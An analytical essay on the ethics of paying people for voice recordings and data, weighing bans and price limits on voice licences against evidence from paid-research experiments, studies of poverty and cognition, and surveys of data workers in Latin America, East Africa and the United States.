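When someone sells a recording of a phone call, the other speaker may not know about the sale. Neon says it records only the user's side unless both people use the app. Jennifer Daniels, a privacy lawyer, told TechCrunch, in *Neon, the No. 2 Social App on the Apple App Store*, that this is "aimed at avoiding wiretap laws", because many American states require both people to consent. Another lawyer, Peter Jackson, suspected that Neon might record whole calls and remove the other person's words only from the transcript, according to The American Bazaar. A user who sells only her own side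 of a call can still sell information about someone else, for example if she mentions her brother's diagnosis.

TechRadar's *This viral app paid users to sell their private phone calls* describes long calls on Neon in which users apparently recorded real-world conversations in secret to earn money. When Neon's security failed, the leak exposed the phone numbers of both people on a call, according to CyberInsider's *Call recording app Neon exposed all user communications in major leak*. The people at the other end bore this risk without being paid or asked. But instead of banning the trade, the law could protect them by requiring both speakers to agree before a company buys any part of a call.

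Relatives are harder to protect in this way. Sisters often sound alike on the phone, so a replica that one licenses might pass for the other. Relatives are also obvious targets for fraud. Lai and Zhang report that Shen's parents cannot tell his AI clone from him. His parents show him videos from well-known accounts, ask if the voice is his and assume he has become successful. He fears someone will use the clone to frighten or cheat them. Shen did not give permission for the clone, but a licensed one would fool his parents just as well.

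A company could hardly get the consent of everyone who would recognise a seller's voice. Giving relatives a veto does not seem right either, since a woman does not need her parents' permission to speak on the radio, where anyone could record her. A ban on sales would not have helped Shen's parents, because whoever cloned his voice had not bought it. Laws against impersonation and fraud address their problem more directly.

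Those who do the same work as the synthetic voice probably have the most to lose. KBEW 98 Country's *Nearly 15 percent of Voice Actors Say They Have Lost Jobs* reports that in a 2026 survey by NAVA, an American association of voice actors, 21% of respondents said they had knowingly lost work to synthetic voices, about six points more than the year before. Some found out when a client told them that the synthetic voice was faster and cheaper. According to NAVA's *The State of Voiceover* (2026), the 1,379 responses came through social media, voiceover groups and the association's contact list. Actors who had lost work may have been more likely to respond, so the true share could be lower.

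Carroll told Royle that she hadn't wanted to train her own replacement. But AI voices already existed, and she decided she might as well be paid for one. That reasoning can be sound for each seller and still leave all of them worse off. Suppose there are 200 narrators in some language. Each licence pays its seller $15 but costs every narrator, including the seller, 10 cents in lost work. Any one narrator gains $14.90 by selling, whatever the others do. If all 200 sell, each receives $15 but loses $20 in work.

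Satz makes a similar argument about child labour. It may make sense for one poor family to send its children to work, but when many do, adult wages fall until poor parents can hardly avoid it. She concludes that people may have some choices only because the law blocks others. A ban on selling voices could similarly protect the 200 narrators from the effects of each other's sales.

This argument has two difficulties. First, customers save what narrators lose, and people do not normally have a right to be protected from cheaper competitors. Second, Satz also objects to child labour because it damages children's ability to make choices as adults, and selling a voice recording does no such damage.

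Second, a working child can do only one child's work, while a developer can use one good recording to serve any number of customers. A ban would therefore have to stop almost every sale to protect narrators' pay. If it applied only to poor sellers, the woman would lose her $10 gain while Carroll's clones stayed on the market. Requiring payment for each use might help narrators more than a partial ban, because customers would have to pay something for every synthetic narration. Carroll already earns commission this way, though the amount per use may be too small to protect anyone's job.

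### A ban, a ceiling and a floor

A legislature that does not want to ban sales could set a maximum or minimum price. Research ethics has mostly worried about high payments, which is why some writers favour ceilings such as the 100-euro limit on incentives. In July 2025, 64 signatories from research ethics and related fields argued against this approach in an open letter, *Pursuing Fair and Just Compensation for Research Participants* (Abadie, Anderson and colleagues, 2025). They wrote that underpayment is far more common than overpayment and a greater ethical concern. When a study of healthy volunteers pays little, the people still willing to join tend to be those who most need money, so a ceiling shifts the risks "down the socioeconomic ladder" without reducing them. The signatories want ethics boards to ask whether a payment is enough instead of whether it is too much.

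Joseph Millum, whose account of coercion as subjection also supports higher pay, signed the letter. It mainly concerns studies that a board has otherwise approved, and most purchases of data have no such approval. But its point about who still takes part when pay is low applies to any market, including one in voices.

Suppose the woman in the invented case has a neighbour who dislikes the licence just as much but has enough to live on, and so will not sell for less than $40. The company wants one recording and will pay up to $60.

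| Rule | Who is willing to sell | Gain to the woman in need | Gain to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule, price of $15 | Only the woman in need | $10 | $45 |
| Ban | Nobody, legally | $0 | $0 |
| Ceiling of $10 | Only the woman in need | $5 | $50 |
| Floor of $45 | Both women | $40 if chosen, otherwise $0 | $15 if it buys |

The ban spares the woman any risk from the licence, but she is again $3 short of her basic needs. The ceiling is worse for her than having no rule, because she grants the same licence for $5 less and the company keeps the difference. It also ensures that the neighbour will never sell, so any risk from the licence will always fall on someone poor. If the ceiling were $7, the woman would still sell and still be $1 short.

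The price floor is much better for whoever gets the sale. Rippon objects that people would still sell kidneys out of desperation even if the minimum price were high. In the invented case, however, at a price of $45, whether the woman sells no longer depends on her need.

But she now has a rival. If the company chooses between the two women by tossing a coin, her average gain is $20, twice what she gets with no rule. If it chooses at random among four applicants, her average gain falls to $10, the same as with no rule, but she would be worse off with the floor because she still needs money for food on the days when she isn't chosen. The company also might not choose at random. Carroll says sellers need a professional microphone and a quiet room, which the neighbour is more likely to have.

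A price floor can also end sales altogether. The start-up that values a recording at $30 would stop buying, and so would the company if the floor were above $60. A floor in one country might send buyers to another. Developers who can pay 250 rupees an hour in Chennai have little reason to pay a high legal minimum in Atlanta, unless they need American voices or kitchens.

A price floor leaves the licence perpetual, and most of the woman's risk comes from the licence. A legislature could instead limit the licence to, say, two years and let both sides agree to renew it. That would reduce Satz's worry about people who sign away a future they cannot predict, and Radcliffe Richards could accept such a limit because the woman could still sell. The company would probably pay less for two years than for ever, but the woman would probably ask for less too, since she objects mainly to indefinite use.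 A lower floor would then be enough.

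## Whether money or poverty distorts judgement

People who want to cap payments often fear that a large sum makes people overlook risks. If they are right, the woman in the invented case would judge the licence less soundly at $45 than at $15. Another worry is that being short of money makes it hard to think clearly, in which case she might judge it badly at either price. Researchers have found little sign that payment makes people overlook risks, and the evidence that poverty impairs thinking is weaker than it first seemed. But most of the research on payment concerns medical studies, and a voice licence carries a different kind of risk.

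### Payment inside real trials

Early experiments asked people whether they would join hypothetical trials. Scott Halpern, an American doctor, ran one in 2004 and found that moderate payments made people more willing to join without acting as undue inducements. But people who say yes to a hypothetical trial don't have to take part, so in *Effectiveness and ethics of incentives for research participation*, Halpern, Volpp and colleagues (2021) tested payments in two real trials. One compared ways to help people with depression stop smoking, and the other tested a programme to get hospital patients walking. The researchers randomly chose how much money to offer each eligible patient for joining.

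Among 654 people invited to the smoking trial, 22% agreed to join without pay, 36% for $200 and 47% for $500. Money made no difference among the 642 invited to the walking trial, where 45% agreed to join without pay, 48% for $100 and 43% for $300.

Payment is supposed to attract more people, so higher enrolment in the smoking trial is not a sign of undue inducement. To test for undue inducement, Halpern and colleagues asked people to rate the trial's risk on a ten-point scale. People who think a trial is risky are usually less likely to join it. If money made them care less about the risk, this difference should shrink as the payment rose, but the researchers found no evidence that it did. They also found no evidence of what they called unjust inducement, where money attracts people on low incomes more strongly than others. Larger payments had no significant effect on how long people spent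 on the risk section of the consent form, how well they understood the trial or whether they felt coerced.

Ngo, Kim and Chiong (2021), in *Evidence for the Ethics of Incentivizing Clinical Trial Enrollment?*, replied that data alone cannot rule out undue inducement. A test of this kind can show only that payment blunts people's sensitivity to risk by less than some limit, and choosing that limit is an ethical question. Suppose that 40% of people would join an unpaid trial they thought was safe, and that with payment 40% would join even if they thought it was risky. By Halpern and colleagues' limit, the payment is an undue inducement if only 25% of those who thought the trial was risky would have joined unpaid, but not if 26% would have.

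They are right about the method, but a much stricter limit would have led to the same conclusion. The limit was an odds ratio of 2, and the highest upper confidence bound in either trial was 1.26, which in the example would be a fall from 40% to about 35%.

Their point about definitions matters more. Many writers think an inducement is undue when it makes a risk look smaller than it is, but the main test measured how much people's own view of the risk affected their decision. A person would pass that test even if the money had persuaded them that a dangerous trial was safe. Halpern and colleagues also checked whether payment changed how risky people thought the trials were. They found no significant effect, but that does not show there was none. Both trials were also fairly safe. Hitsman, one of the researchers, said in a report carried by Medical Xpress (2021) that incentives might work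 differently for riskier treatments, such as those for cancer.

### Whether money draws in the poor

Al and colleagues worry about offers that people cannot resist, and also that large incentives will disproportionately attract poor people and leave them with an unfair share of the burdens of research. The £100 experiment they cite gives the second worry little support. For *Does offering an incentive payment improve recruitment to clinical trials* (2015), Jennings, MacDonald and colleagues sent 1,015 patients in the east of Scotland letters inviting them to trials of drugs for arthritis, gout and high blood pressure. About half the letters, chosen at random, offered £100 for attending a screening visit and signing a consent form. The offer raised the share who replied positively from 25% to 32%.

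The researchers also compared areas by how deprived they were. In areas of middling deprivation, the money raised positive replies from 24% to 37%. It made no significant difference in the most or the least deprived areas, but these two groups had only about 230 to 270 people each, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Postcodes are also only a rough guide to whether a particular person is short of money.

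Benson, Patel and colleagues (2026) reanalysed Halpern's data in *Financial incentives to address representativeness in randomized clinical trials* and found that payment was associated with a smaller gap in enrolment between Black and White patients. They welcomed this, because trials should include the kinds of people who will use the treatment. Someone worried about unjust inducement could describe the same change as money drawing a disadvantaged group into research. Which description is better depends on what people are joining. Getting help to give up smoking is probably no great burden, but the same shift would be more troubling if it brought poor people into perpetual licences that others refused.

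### What people infer from the price

A high payment can also make people more careful. In three experiments reported in *Informative inducement*, Cryder, London and colleagues (2010) described potentially risky studies to Americans and varied the pay. Higher pay made people more willing to take part, but it also made them think the study was riskier and spend longer reading about the risks. George Loewenstein, one of the researchers, said in Washington University in St. Louis' *Human guinea pigs link pay and risk levels* that "people assume that studies that don't pay much aren't risky."

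This could mislead people who sell data. Objectways pays 250 rupees an hour in Chennai because people there will work for that, and they can't tell from the rate what might happen to the footage. The woman might think the same licence less dangerous at $15 than at $45. If so, a price ceiling meant to protect her judgement would impair it.

The warning effect may depend on people having attention to spare. Mantzari, Vogt and Marteau (2014), in *Does incentivising pill-taking ‘crowd out’ risk-information processing?*, invited 275 people from London universities, mostly students, to be screened for a trial of a memory pill. The participants did not know that the trial was invented. The researchers offered them nothing, £25 or £1,000 on top of travel expenses, and asked some of them to remember a five-digit number throughout. They recorded how long each person spent on the page about the pill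 and its side effects.

| Offer | Average time on the page, no number to remember | Average time on the page, remembering a number |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38 seconds | 133 seconds |
| £25 | 67 seconds | 61 seconds |
| £1,000 | 304 seconds | 49 seconds |

People offered money read for longer than those offered nothing when they had no number to remember, but for less than half as long when they had to remember a five-digit number. This is worrying if unpaid rent occupies the mind in the same way. But the offers did not measurably change how risky people thought the pill was or how much they knew about its side effects. Oddly, people offered nothing read for more than three times as long when they had a number to remember as when they didn't. Each group had only about 45 people, so the result needs repeating, as Mantzari and colleagues acknowledge.

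### Eating insects for money

None of these experiments showed whether people who accepted a payment had made a mistake. Ambuehl (2024) measured this in *An experimental test of whether financial incentives constitute undue inducement in decision-making*. He offered 671 American undergraduates either $3 or $30 to eat insects such as mealworms and mole crickets. They chose a video on either why they might want to eat insects or why they might not, then decided whether to accept. After they had decided, he handed them the insects, which they had to look at, touch and inevitably smell. They then stated the smallest payment they would now take to eat them. If a student had accepted $30 but now wanted $45, the mistake was worth $15.

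More students chose the encouraging video when offered $30 (89%) than when offered $3 (81%), but the higher offer did not make their decisions worse. About a fifth of the choices at $3 were mistakes, compared with just under a tenth at $30. Ambuehl then allowed for the possibility that the first offer had influenced the prices students named later. On that analysis, the higher payment increased losses as well as gains, but however heavily he weighted the losses, the results never justified allowing the deal at $3 and forbidding it at $30.

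A second experiment offered 406 people between €20 and €80 to risk losing €100. Participants could consult a bold adviser, who tended to recommend accepting, or a cautious one. Higher pay led more of them to choose the bold adviser. Mistakes were common, but not noticeably more common at higher pay, even when the loss would come three months after the payment.

Ambuehl explains why someone who looks for encouragement need not be irrational. Wrongly refusing $30 means a bigger loss than wrongly refusing $3, and wrongly accepting it means a smaller one, so at the higher price it makes sense to consult someone more likely to recommend accepting. This weakens a common argument for capping payments, which treats biased attention as proof of bad judgement. However, some people in both experiments chose badly at every price. Anyone who cares much more about these people's losses than about everyone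 else's gains has a reason to forbid the deal altogether, but not to limit the pay.

### Volunteers in a Kenyan malaria study

The students deciding whether to eat a cricket were not short of food. *Ethical considerations around volunteer payments in a malaria human infection study* (Chi, Owino and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with people much closer to the position of the woman in the invented case. Researchers at Kilifi, on the Kenyan coast, had injected healthy adults with malaria parasites and kept them in a guesthouse for up to 25 days, treating anyone who fell ill. Most local people made their living from small farms, fishing, tourism or petty trade. The study paid volunteers 2,000 shillings (about $20) a day, in a lump sum at the end. Chi and colleagues spoke to 37 volunteers, some of them again 12 to 18 months later, and to 60 staff members and community representatives.

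Money was one of the main reasons people joined the malaria study, but they had also thought about the danger. They trusted the institute, had heard from earlier volunteers and regarded malaria as a common illness that doctors could easily treat. They had to pass a quiz before joining, and more than a year later they still generally understood what the study was for. But the quiz was multiple choice, so it could not show how well they understood the burdens beforehand. During the study, some began to worry that the injection had contained something deadlier, such as HIV.

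The payment was a strong incentive. Far more people wanted to join than had volunteered for ordinary vaccine and drug trials in the area. One man stayed under a mosquito net beforehand because catching malaria naturally would have disqualified him. In one group, volunteers urged each other not to report symptoms, since treatment ended their stay and therefore their pay. Regular blood tests would have revealed any hidden infection before long. Some women accepted contraception they did not want because the study required it. One said, "I had no choice, I have to use it".

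Yet no former volunteer expressed regret, and most said they would join a similar study again. The two who would not gave reasons unrelated to the amount of money. Volunteers had spent the payment on school fees, cows, stock for small shops and a funeral. Several admitted they had expected it to change their lives more than it did. Their clearest mistake was therefore about the money rather than the malaria. The commenter who expected $900 a month from Neon made a similar mistake.

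Chi and colleagues concluded that the payment was probably not too high. They suggested paying weekly instead of in a lump sum and letting former volunteers talk to new ones. This seems sensible, because the pressure to hide symptoms came from tying pay to the length of the stay, and halving the daily rate would not have removed it. The interviews are limited evidence. Nobody received a different rate for comparison, and the interviewers worked for the institute that had run the study. When asked if the money was enough, one volunteer wondered "what will you object there", comparing the institute to an employer who has already named the wage.

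People's lack of regret is evidence that the money did not distort their judgement. The cases of women who took unwanted contraception are harder to dismiss, but these women seem to have understood what they were doing and disliked it. Their cases fit Al and colleagues' worry about reluctance better than a worry about misjudgement.

### Poverty and clear thinking

If poverty itself impairs judgement, a seller might decide badly whatever the buyer pays. This idea became popular after *Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function* (Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2013) reported two studies. In the first, prompting people to think about their finances lowered the scores of poor participants on mental tests but not those of well-off ones. In the second, the same Indian sugarcane farmers did worse on mental tests before the harvest, when money was short, than after it. The difference was about as large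 as the effect of losing a night's sleep. The paper proposes that money worries take up mental capacity, leaving less for everything else.

However, farmers work hard to prepare for the harvest, so stress and tiredness could also explain the lower scores. *The Impact of Financial Resources on Cognitive Performance* (Szecsi, Kolumban and colleagues, 2025) reports mixed results from later studies. Researchers found similar harvest effects in Zambia and Uganda, although the Ugandan effects were implausibly large, and found none in Brazil. An American study that tested people before and after payday found no difference. But Indian workers who received nearly a month's wages early made fewer attention errors than those still waiting to be paid.

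The cleanest test of whether poverty impairs cognitive performance is to give some poor people money at random. BarnabasSzaszi and others did this in Liberia, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Does alleviating poverty increase cognitive performance?* (2023). They gave 251 poor people $200, about three times their monthly income, and compared them with 222 who got nothing, after a few weeks and again after about a year. Szecsi and colleagues, including Szaszi, say that neither this trial nor similar ones in the United States and Canada consistently reproduced the effect.

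A meta-analysis pooled 26 results from studies that could show cause and effect. On average, having more money improved mental performance by 0.06 standard deviations, equivalent to about one point on an IQ test. The data were compatible with anything from no effect to nearly three points, and the evidence for any effect was inconclusive. Payday studies pointed towards no effect and cash-transfer studies towards a small one, but both conclusions depended on the method of analysis.

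de Almeida, Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Financial scarcity and cognitive performance*, reached a less reassuring figure by including studies that simply compared poorer people with richer ones. In those data, scarcity went with performance that was 0.43 standard deviations lower. Once they accounted for education, the gap fell to 0.15, or about two IQ points. Much of the difference therefore goes with schooling, and a poor seller who left school early might find a licence hard to read even in a week when she had plenty of money. The remedy for that is a clearer licence.

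Even the original estimate would not clearly undermine consent. People who have slept badly sign tenancy agreements and take jobs, and nobody treats those agreements as void. An effect of one or two IQ points matters much less, unless it is concentrated in the worst moments. A recent experiment suggests the effect may be uneven. In *Scarcity, cognition, and health decision-making*, Zhu, You and colleagues (2026) asked 479 adults in two poor rural regions of China to imagine an urgent expense of either 1,000 or 20,000 yuan. In Yunnan, people who imagined the larger bill got 55% of a set of puzzles right, while those who imagined the smaller one got 62% right. In Shaanxi, where incomes were less than half as high, the size of the bill made no significant difference.

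The same worry did not lead people to take more risks. When Zhu and colleagues asked people in Yunnan to choose between vaccines with different benefits and side effects, 82% of those who had imagined the larger bill chose the safest option, compared with 65% of the others. Choices about monetary gambles did not change significantly in either region. It is hard to say whether licensing a voice is more like choosing a vaccine or taking a monetary gamble.

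### Whether scarcity hides the small print

Another theory, more directly relevant to a licence, holds that scarcity produces "tunnelling", in which people concentrate on what they lack and neglect everything else. A seller who was tunnelling would focus on the $15 and overlook the word "perpetual" in the licence.

The main evidence comes from a game in a 2012 study by Shah and colleagues. Players shot blueberries at targets. "Rich" players got 15 shots a round and "poor" players got three. Some players could borrow shots from later rounds at 100% interest. The poor players borrowed much more and did worse as a result, apparently because they were too absorbed in the current round to notice the later shots they were giving up.

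tho Pesch, Langenhoff and Srinivasan (2026), in *Revisiting evidence for an attentional tunneling effect caused by scarcity*, reanalysed the data and found a simpler explanation. Players could borrow only after running out of shots, which happened to the poor in 45% of rounds and to the rich in 2%. When poor players did have the option to borrow, they turned it down 31% of the time, while rich players never did. The poor borrowed more because they kept running out, and this says nothing about how carefully they considered the interest.

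The theory could still be true. De Almeida and colleagues describe an experiment in which people on a small budget looked harder at the prices on a menu and were more likely to miss a notice about a discount that would have helped them. Missing that notice is fairly close to missing a clause in a licence. But Pesch and colleagues think the other studies usually cited for tunnelling support only part of it, so the theory is a weak basis for treating poor sellers as unable to read a contract.

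### From a medical trial to a voice licence

This is more reassuring about some kinds of data work than others. Rani N., who films herself folding towels, knows after one shift what the work is like, much as Ambuehl's students knew about the insects once they had smelled them. If high pay tempted her into a job she hated, she would find out quickly and could leave.

A perpetual licence gives no such feedback. Ambuehl's second experiment came closest to this situation, because the loss could arrive three months later, but the amount was fixed at €100 and the chance of losing it was between 20% and 80%. Nobody can give the woman comparable figures for what future holders of her licence will do. This also limits what Halpern's test could reveal about her, because the test shows whether people act on the risk they perceive. If every seller wrongly thinks a licence is harmless, they will all pass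 the test.

Medical volunteers are protected from some of their own mistakes. Jamrozik and Selgelid (2020) report in *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings* that no participants are known to have died in modern infection studies approved by ethics committees, and that lasting harm is extremely rare, though some cases may have gone unpublished. Most writers on the subject think such studies should use only diseases that doctors can treat or that clear up without serious harm. A Kenyan volunteer who underestimated malaria still had a clinician checking his blood. Emanuel's argument that payment cannot unduly induce people depends on this kind of review, and the good results of these experiments partly depend on it too.

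Volunteers can also learn from other people. The Kenyans could ask neighbours who had been through the study, and both of Ambuehl's advisers gave useful, if imperfect, advice. Someone selling a voice may have only the buyer to ask. It may be reasonable to listen to an adviser who leans towards yes, but only if that adviser sometimes says no. Ambuehl, Ockenfels and Stewart (2022) also found in *Who Opts In* that payment changes the mix of people who take part, through what they learn before deciding. This effect is stronger where information is harder to get, and a licence with no end date is an extreme case of information being hard to get.

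The experiments on payment also provide little evidence about people in serious need. None aimed to recruit people who could not cover their basic needs, and none paid anyone for a recording of their voice or face. The Kenyan interviews are more relevant to serious need, but they were not an experiment. There is therefore no good reason to assume that payment or poverty distorts the woman's judgement of her licence, but there is not much evidence that they don't.

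### A trial that could settle the question

A better test would use real offers, real licences and people who are short of money. Researchers could recruit adults who are interested in recording work and cannot reliably pay for food and rent, and then assign three things at random:

- Half the participants would receive enough cash to cover their basic needs for three months, whether or not they sold anything. The rest would receive the same sum when the three months were over.
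- Half would be offered $15 for an hour of recording, and half $45.
- Half would see a two-year licence for training speech recognition only. The others would see a perpetual licence that the company could transfer and use to copy their voices.

Everyone would get the same explanation of the licence. Before deciding, they would answer questions about it, such as whether they could cancel it and whether the company could sell it on, and would estimate the chance of different kinds of misuse. If people still waiting for the cash understood the licence less well than those who already had it, need would be distorting their judgement. If people offered $45 understood it less well than people offered $15, the payment would be distorting their judgement. The researchers should also check whether payment reduces understanding only among people in need, as Mantzari's reading times suggest it might.

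More sales among people in need would not show that they had misjudged anything, because someone who needs money for food has a good reason to accept a licence she would otherwise refuse.

The trial therefore needs a second measurement. At the start, the researchers would ask everyone for the lowest price they would accept if their bills were already paid. After three months, once everyone had received the cash and had time to catch up on bills, the researchers would play each seller a synthetic copy of her own voice, explain how people have misused such copies, and ask for the lowest price at which she would let the licence stand. This step would serve the same purpose as handing over the insects. The woman in the invented case would say $40 both times, which would show that she had sold for $15 out of need but with a fair idea of what she was giving up. If she said $40 at first and $400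 later, she had misjudged either the licence or her own feelings about it. People who had the cash from the start might misjudge just as badly, so the researchers would need to compare the size of the error in the two groups.

The trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose that 70% of people with the cash understood that they could not cancel the perpetual licence, compared with 60% of people without it. Researchers would need about 700 people who had seen that licence to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need about 2,800 to find out whether payment lowered understanding by ten points more among people in need than among the others. These numbers are manageable. A trial that used general mental tests to look for an effect of 0.06 standard deviations would need about 8,700 people, and researchers would learn less about licences from it.

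An ethics board would rightly hesitate to let researchers buy perpetual rights from people who cannot afford food. The researchers could keep every recording, cancel all the licences after the last interview and pay everyone the higher price, much as the Scottish team eventually paid £100 to all the patients who signed. But participants would have to believe that the licences were permanent, which would involve some deception. The alternative is to tell them truthfully that chance will decide which few licences take effect, but this leaves a few people with the risk.

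If the trial showed that need or payment badly distorted people's understanding, defenders of payment would have to accept that some sellers had not validly consented, even though nobody had threatened them. If it showed that sellers in need fully understood the licence but would have refused it if they could already pay their bills, both sides could cite the result as support. Wertheimer would say that the sellers had made a sound decision in bad circumstances, while Olsaretti would say that they had not made it voluntarily.

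## What alternatives data workers have

The woman in the invented case can earn only $5 a day elsewhere, but that figure is an assumption. For real data workers, researchers have to find out what else they could do, what it pays and what happens if they refuse. Since 2020, researchers have put these questions to workers in Latin America, East Africa and the United States, but nearly always about labelling data rather than selling recordings.

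Some of the workers they met had no other income. Others could have earned money another way, but it would have paid less or been harder. The rest already had enough to live on and did data work for extra money.

Worse-paid work is an acceptable alternative only if it covers basic needs. A waiter who rates chatbot answers for a dollar an hour more than the restaurant paid could go back to waiting tables, but the woman's casual work would not pay her enough to live on.

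### When local wages do not buy food

Venezuela's economy collapsed after oil prices fell in 2014, and many Venezuelans turned to online platforms that pay in dollars. Posada (2026), in *Platform Extractivism*, argues that the platforms took advantage of this instability to get cheap labour from vulnerable people. The pandemic forced him to do his fieldwork online, he told Hendrix (2026) in *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*.

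Posada's *Embedded Reproduction in Platform Data Work* draws on interviews with 38 workers between February and August 2021. He found them through eleven online groups and other workers. Most lived in Venezuela, where they classified images, transcribed text or checked search results for three platforms. None lived alone, and for most, the platform provided most or all of the household's income.

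These Venezuelan data workers had very poor alternatives. Melba, who had retired from the state oil company, said her monthly pension was worth about a dollar and would not buy half a dozen eggs. Posada (2024), in *Deeply Embedded Wages*, quotes Enrique, whose wife earned the minimum wage of seven million bolivars a month when a dollar cost three million. A bag of maize flour cost nearly that much. He thought food alone cost about $50 a week.

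*The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), which Posada co-wrote, found that Venezuelan data workers earned between $15 and $60 a week, averaging about $20. Workers put the monthly minimum wage at about $1 in March 2021, while a university survey that spring put it below $20. By either figure, labelling paid several times as much as a minimum-wage job, but the average worker earned less than half of what Enrique needed for food.

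Most of these people had some other way to earn. After the oil company laid off Olivia, a petroleum engineer, she made data work her main job, while several of her relatives started selling food or doing hair and beauty work. Juan's alternative was exhausting farm work in Colombia, for up to 14 hours a day, and he had to leave his country to do it. He much preferred labelling at home.

A survey by Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025), in *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America*, suggests that this dependence was common. They posted a questionnaire as a paid task on two international platforms in 2021 and 2022. Of the 214 Venezuelans who answered, 75% said data work was their main income, and 68% spent the money mostly on necessities. The work paid them $70 a month on average. Venezuela's average monthly wage was $138 by one later estimate, so some local jobs paid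 more, but even $138 did not cover a household's basic food.

Venezuelans could more easily refuse this kind of work before their country's crisis deepened. *Characterizing the Global Crowd Workforce* (2018) compared two surveys of people who did small tasks on the platform CrowdFlower. The share of Venezuelans who relied on it as their main income rose from 29% to 41.5% between the surveys, while the share in most other countries hardly changed. The rise was most likely because the rest of Venezuela's economy got worse. Whether someone can refuse an offer therefore depends on when and where the buyer makes it, and findings from 2021 may not describe Venezuela today.

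### When other work pays worse

Sama, an American company with offices in Kenya and Uganda, labels images for AI developers and has also moderated content for Meta. It tries to hire people who have been poor or out of work, and says this lifts them out of poverty. In *The poverty of ethical AI*, Muldoon, Cant and colleagues (2023) tested that claim at two centres in Nairobi and one in Gulu, in northern Uganda. They interviewed 46 workers and managers in April and May 2023, and also spoke to current and former workers they found without the company's help.

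Sama's staff had calculated a living wage of 27,469 shillings a month in Kenya, about $201. One worker said newcomers started on 20,000 shillings, or 73% of that. In Uganda, the lowest-paid workers reported base pay between 76% and 98% of the living wage for Gulu. Managers said everyone reached the living wage once bonuses and benefits were included. A living wage also covers schooling and unexpected bills for a whole family, so someone who earns less may still be able to eat and pay rent. But some workers said their pay did not meet their daily needs, and some took out high-interest loans.

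Workers would have struggled to hold a second job, since they were on site for about ten hours a day, five days a week, and many spent another two to four hours travelling. Most interviewees had contracts of one to three months. When a project ended, Sama put workers "on the bench", where they waited without pay, sometimes for months. One man who had lived on the street for two years was glad to have the job but said he would leave at once for a better one.

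Employers argue that workers like him are better off with the job than without it, and they have good evidence. One Sama manager estimated that the company paid 10% to 15% more than similar outsourcing companies in the region, and workers who had been at those companies agreed that Sama was among the better employers. Some had cleared their debts or paid for further study. Muldoon and colleagues also cite a randomised trial that researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran from 2017 to 2020. People who received training and a job with Sama earned 40% more on average over three years than people who did not.

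The trial also gives a rough idea of what workers' alternatives were worth. If people with a Sama job earned 40% more, those without one earned about 71% as much on average, though some may have earned nothing. Sama advertises a much larger gain, a 3.6-fold rise in earnings when workers join. Both figures could be right, because Sama compares workers' earnings with what they earned before joining, when many were unemployed, and some of them would have found other work without Sama.

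Platforms in Venezuela could make the same argument even more strongly, since $20 a week was far more than the minimum wage. That gap shows that taking the job was sensible and that closing the platforms would have hurt workers, but not that the pay was fair.

Sama's later conduct suggests that it could have paid more. Muldoon and colleagues were working for Fairwork, the Oxford project on working conditions. Fairwork gave Sama zero out of ten in August 2023. By December, Sama had raised every labeller's base pay to the living wage and made 12-month contracts standard, and its score had risen to five. However, managers said that two of its main investors, a development fund and a pension fund, would accept lower profits. A competitor with less patient investors might lose its clients if it did the same.

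### When data work is a second income

Tubaro and colleagues surveyed 220 data workers in Argentina, and about two thirds described data work as extra income. They earned an average of $83 a month from it, when a registered employee earned about $614 and the legal minimum wage was $174. Over half saved the money, because the peso was losing value to inflation and the platforms paid in dollars. Among people with a salaried job, only 7% relied on data tasks as their main income, so most of them could stop whenever a task looked unpleasant.

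Of the 477 Brazilians surveyed in 2023, 34% relied on data work as their main income, only slightly more than in Argentina. But their households took in an average of $359 a month from all sources, and just over half of them lived in cities where one person needed about $1,038 a month. Nearly two thirds were women, most of whom had children to look after. Respondents earned an average of $112 a month for about 15.5 hours of work a week, or roughly $1.70 an hour. Someone this short of money may be unable to give up even her smallest source of income.

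*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* describes the same problem in the United States. The Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Most rated search results or chatbot answers for companies that supply Google and other developers. Only 45% had no other job, but 86% worried about paying their bills, 25% received public assistance and 22% had been homeless at some point because they could not afford housing.

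The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Two thirds of workers spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% of workers were paid for that time. Three unpaid hours a week would cut the median worker's real rate to about $13.60 an hour, just below Missouri's minimum wage at the time, $13.75. Eight unpaid hours would cut it to under $12.

Some of these workers could not have taken an ordinary job at the same wage, even if there was one nearby. About a third had a disability. One had left a job on a campus after catching COVID three times, with worse lasting symptoms each time. Another worked while her daughter played and napped because she could not afford childcare. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* describes a survey of more than 5,000 data workers in Europe. Many were highly educated but had trouble getting other work, for instance because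 they were migrants or cared for relatives.

### What happens to people who refuse

Someone who cannot give up data work may still be free to turn down a particular task. On Workerhub, Posada's name for one of the three platforms he studied, people chose their own tasks. One worker, Alcides, avoided classifying pornography because his younger siblings were at home. The other two usually assigned tasks, which could appear in the middle of the night and disappear soon afterwards.

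Complaining was riskier. Mario was paid by the hour on the platform Posada calls Tasksource. When it failed to count a night's work, he contacted the moderators in the morning, and by evening they had removed him from the group. Posada found that workers expelled from a platform lost any earnings they had not yet received. Some workers used Facebook to propose a strike, but it didn't happen because others depended too heavily on the platform. *Uninvited Protagonists*, a study of Spanish-speaking data workers with a focus on Venezuela, likewise found that they coped and adapted more than they resisted.

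At Sama, people who missed their targets or complained risked not having their contracts renewed. One worker said managers answered complaints about tiredness by reminding people that they would lose their jobs if the client left. Managers said about 40,000 people had applied for work and another 1,000 were on standby, so Sama could easily replace workers. Interviewees said some male managers would give women jobs only in return for sex.

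In the American survey, 31% of workers said a company had suspended them, and most of those went unpaid while suspended. One man reportedly lost access to nearly $1,000 in his account for two years. Employers had asked 70% of respondents to sign a consent form for disturbing content. Most said they could opt out or move to another project, but 11% said they would be fired if they did not sign. A worker for Telus, one of Google's suppliers, had watched videos of people dying and of cats being tortured. The worker said that opting out was possible but might leave them with no tasks.

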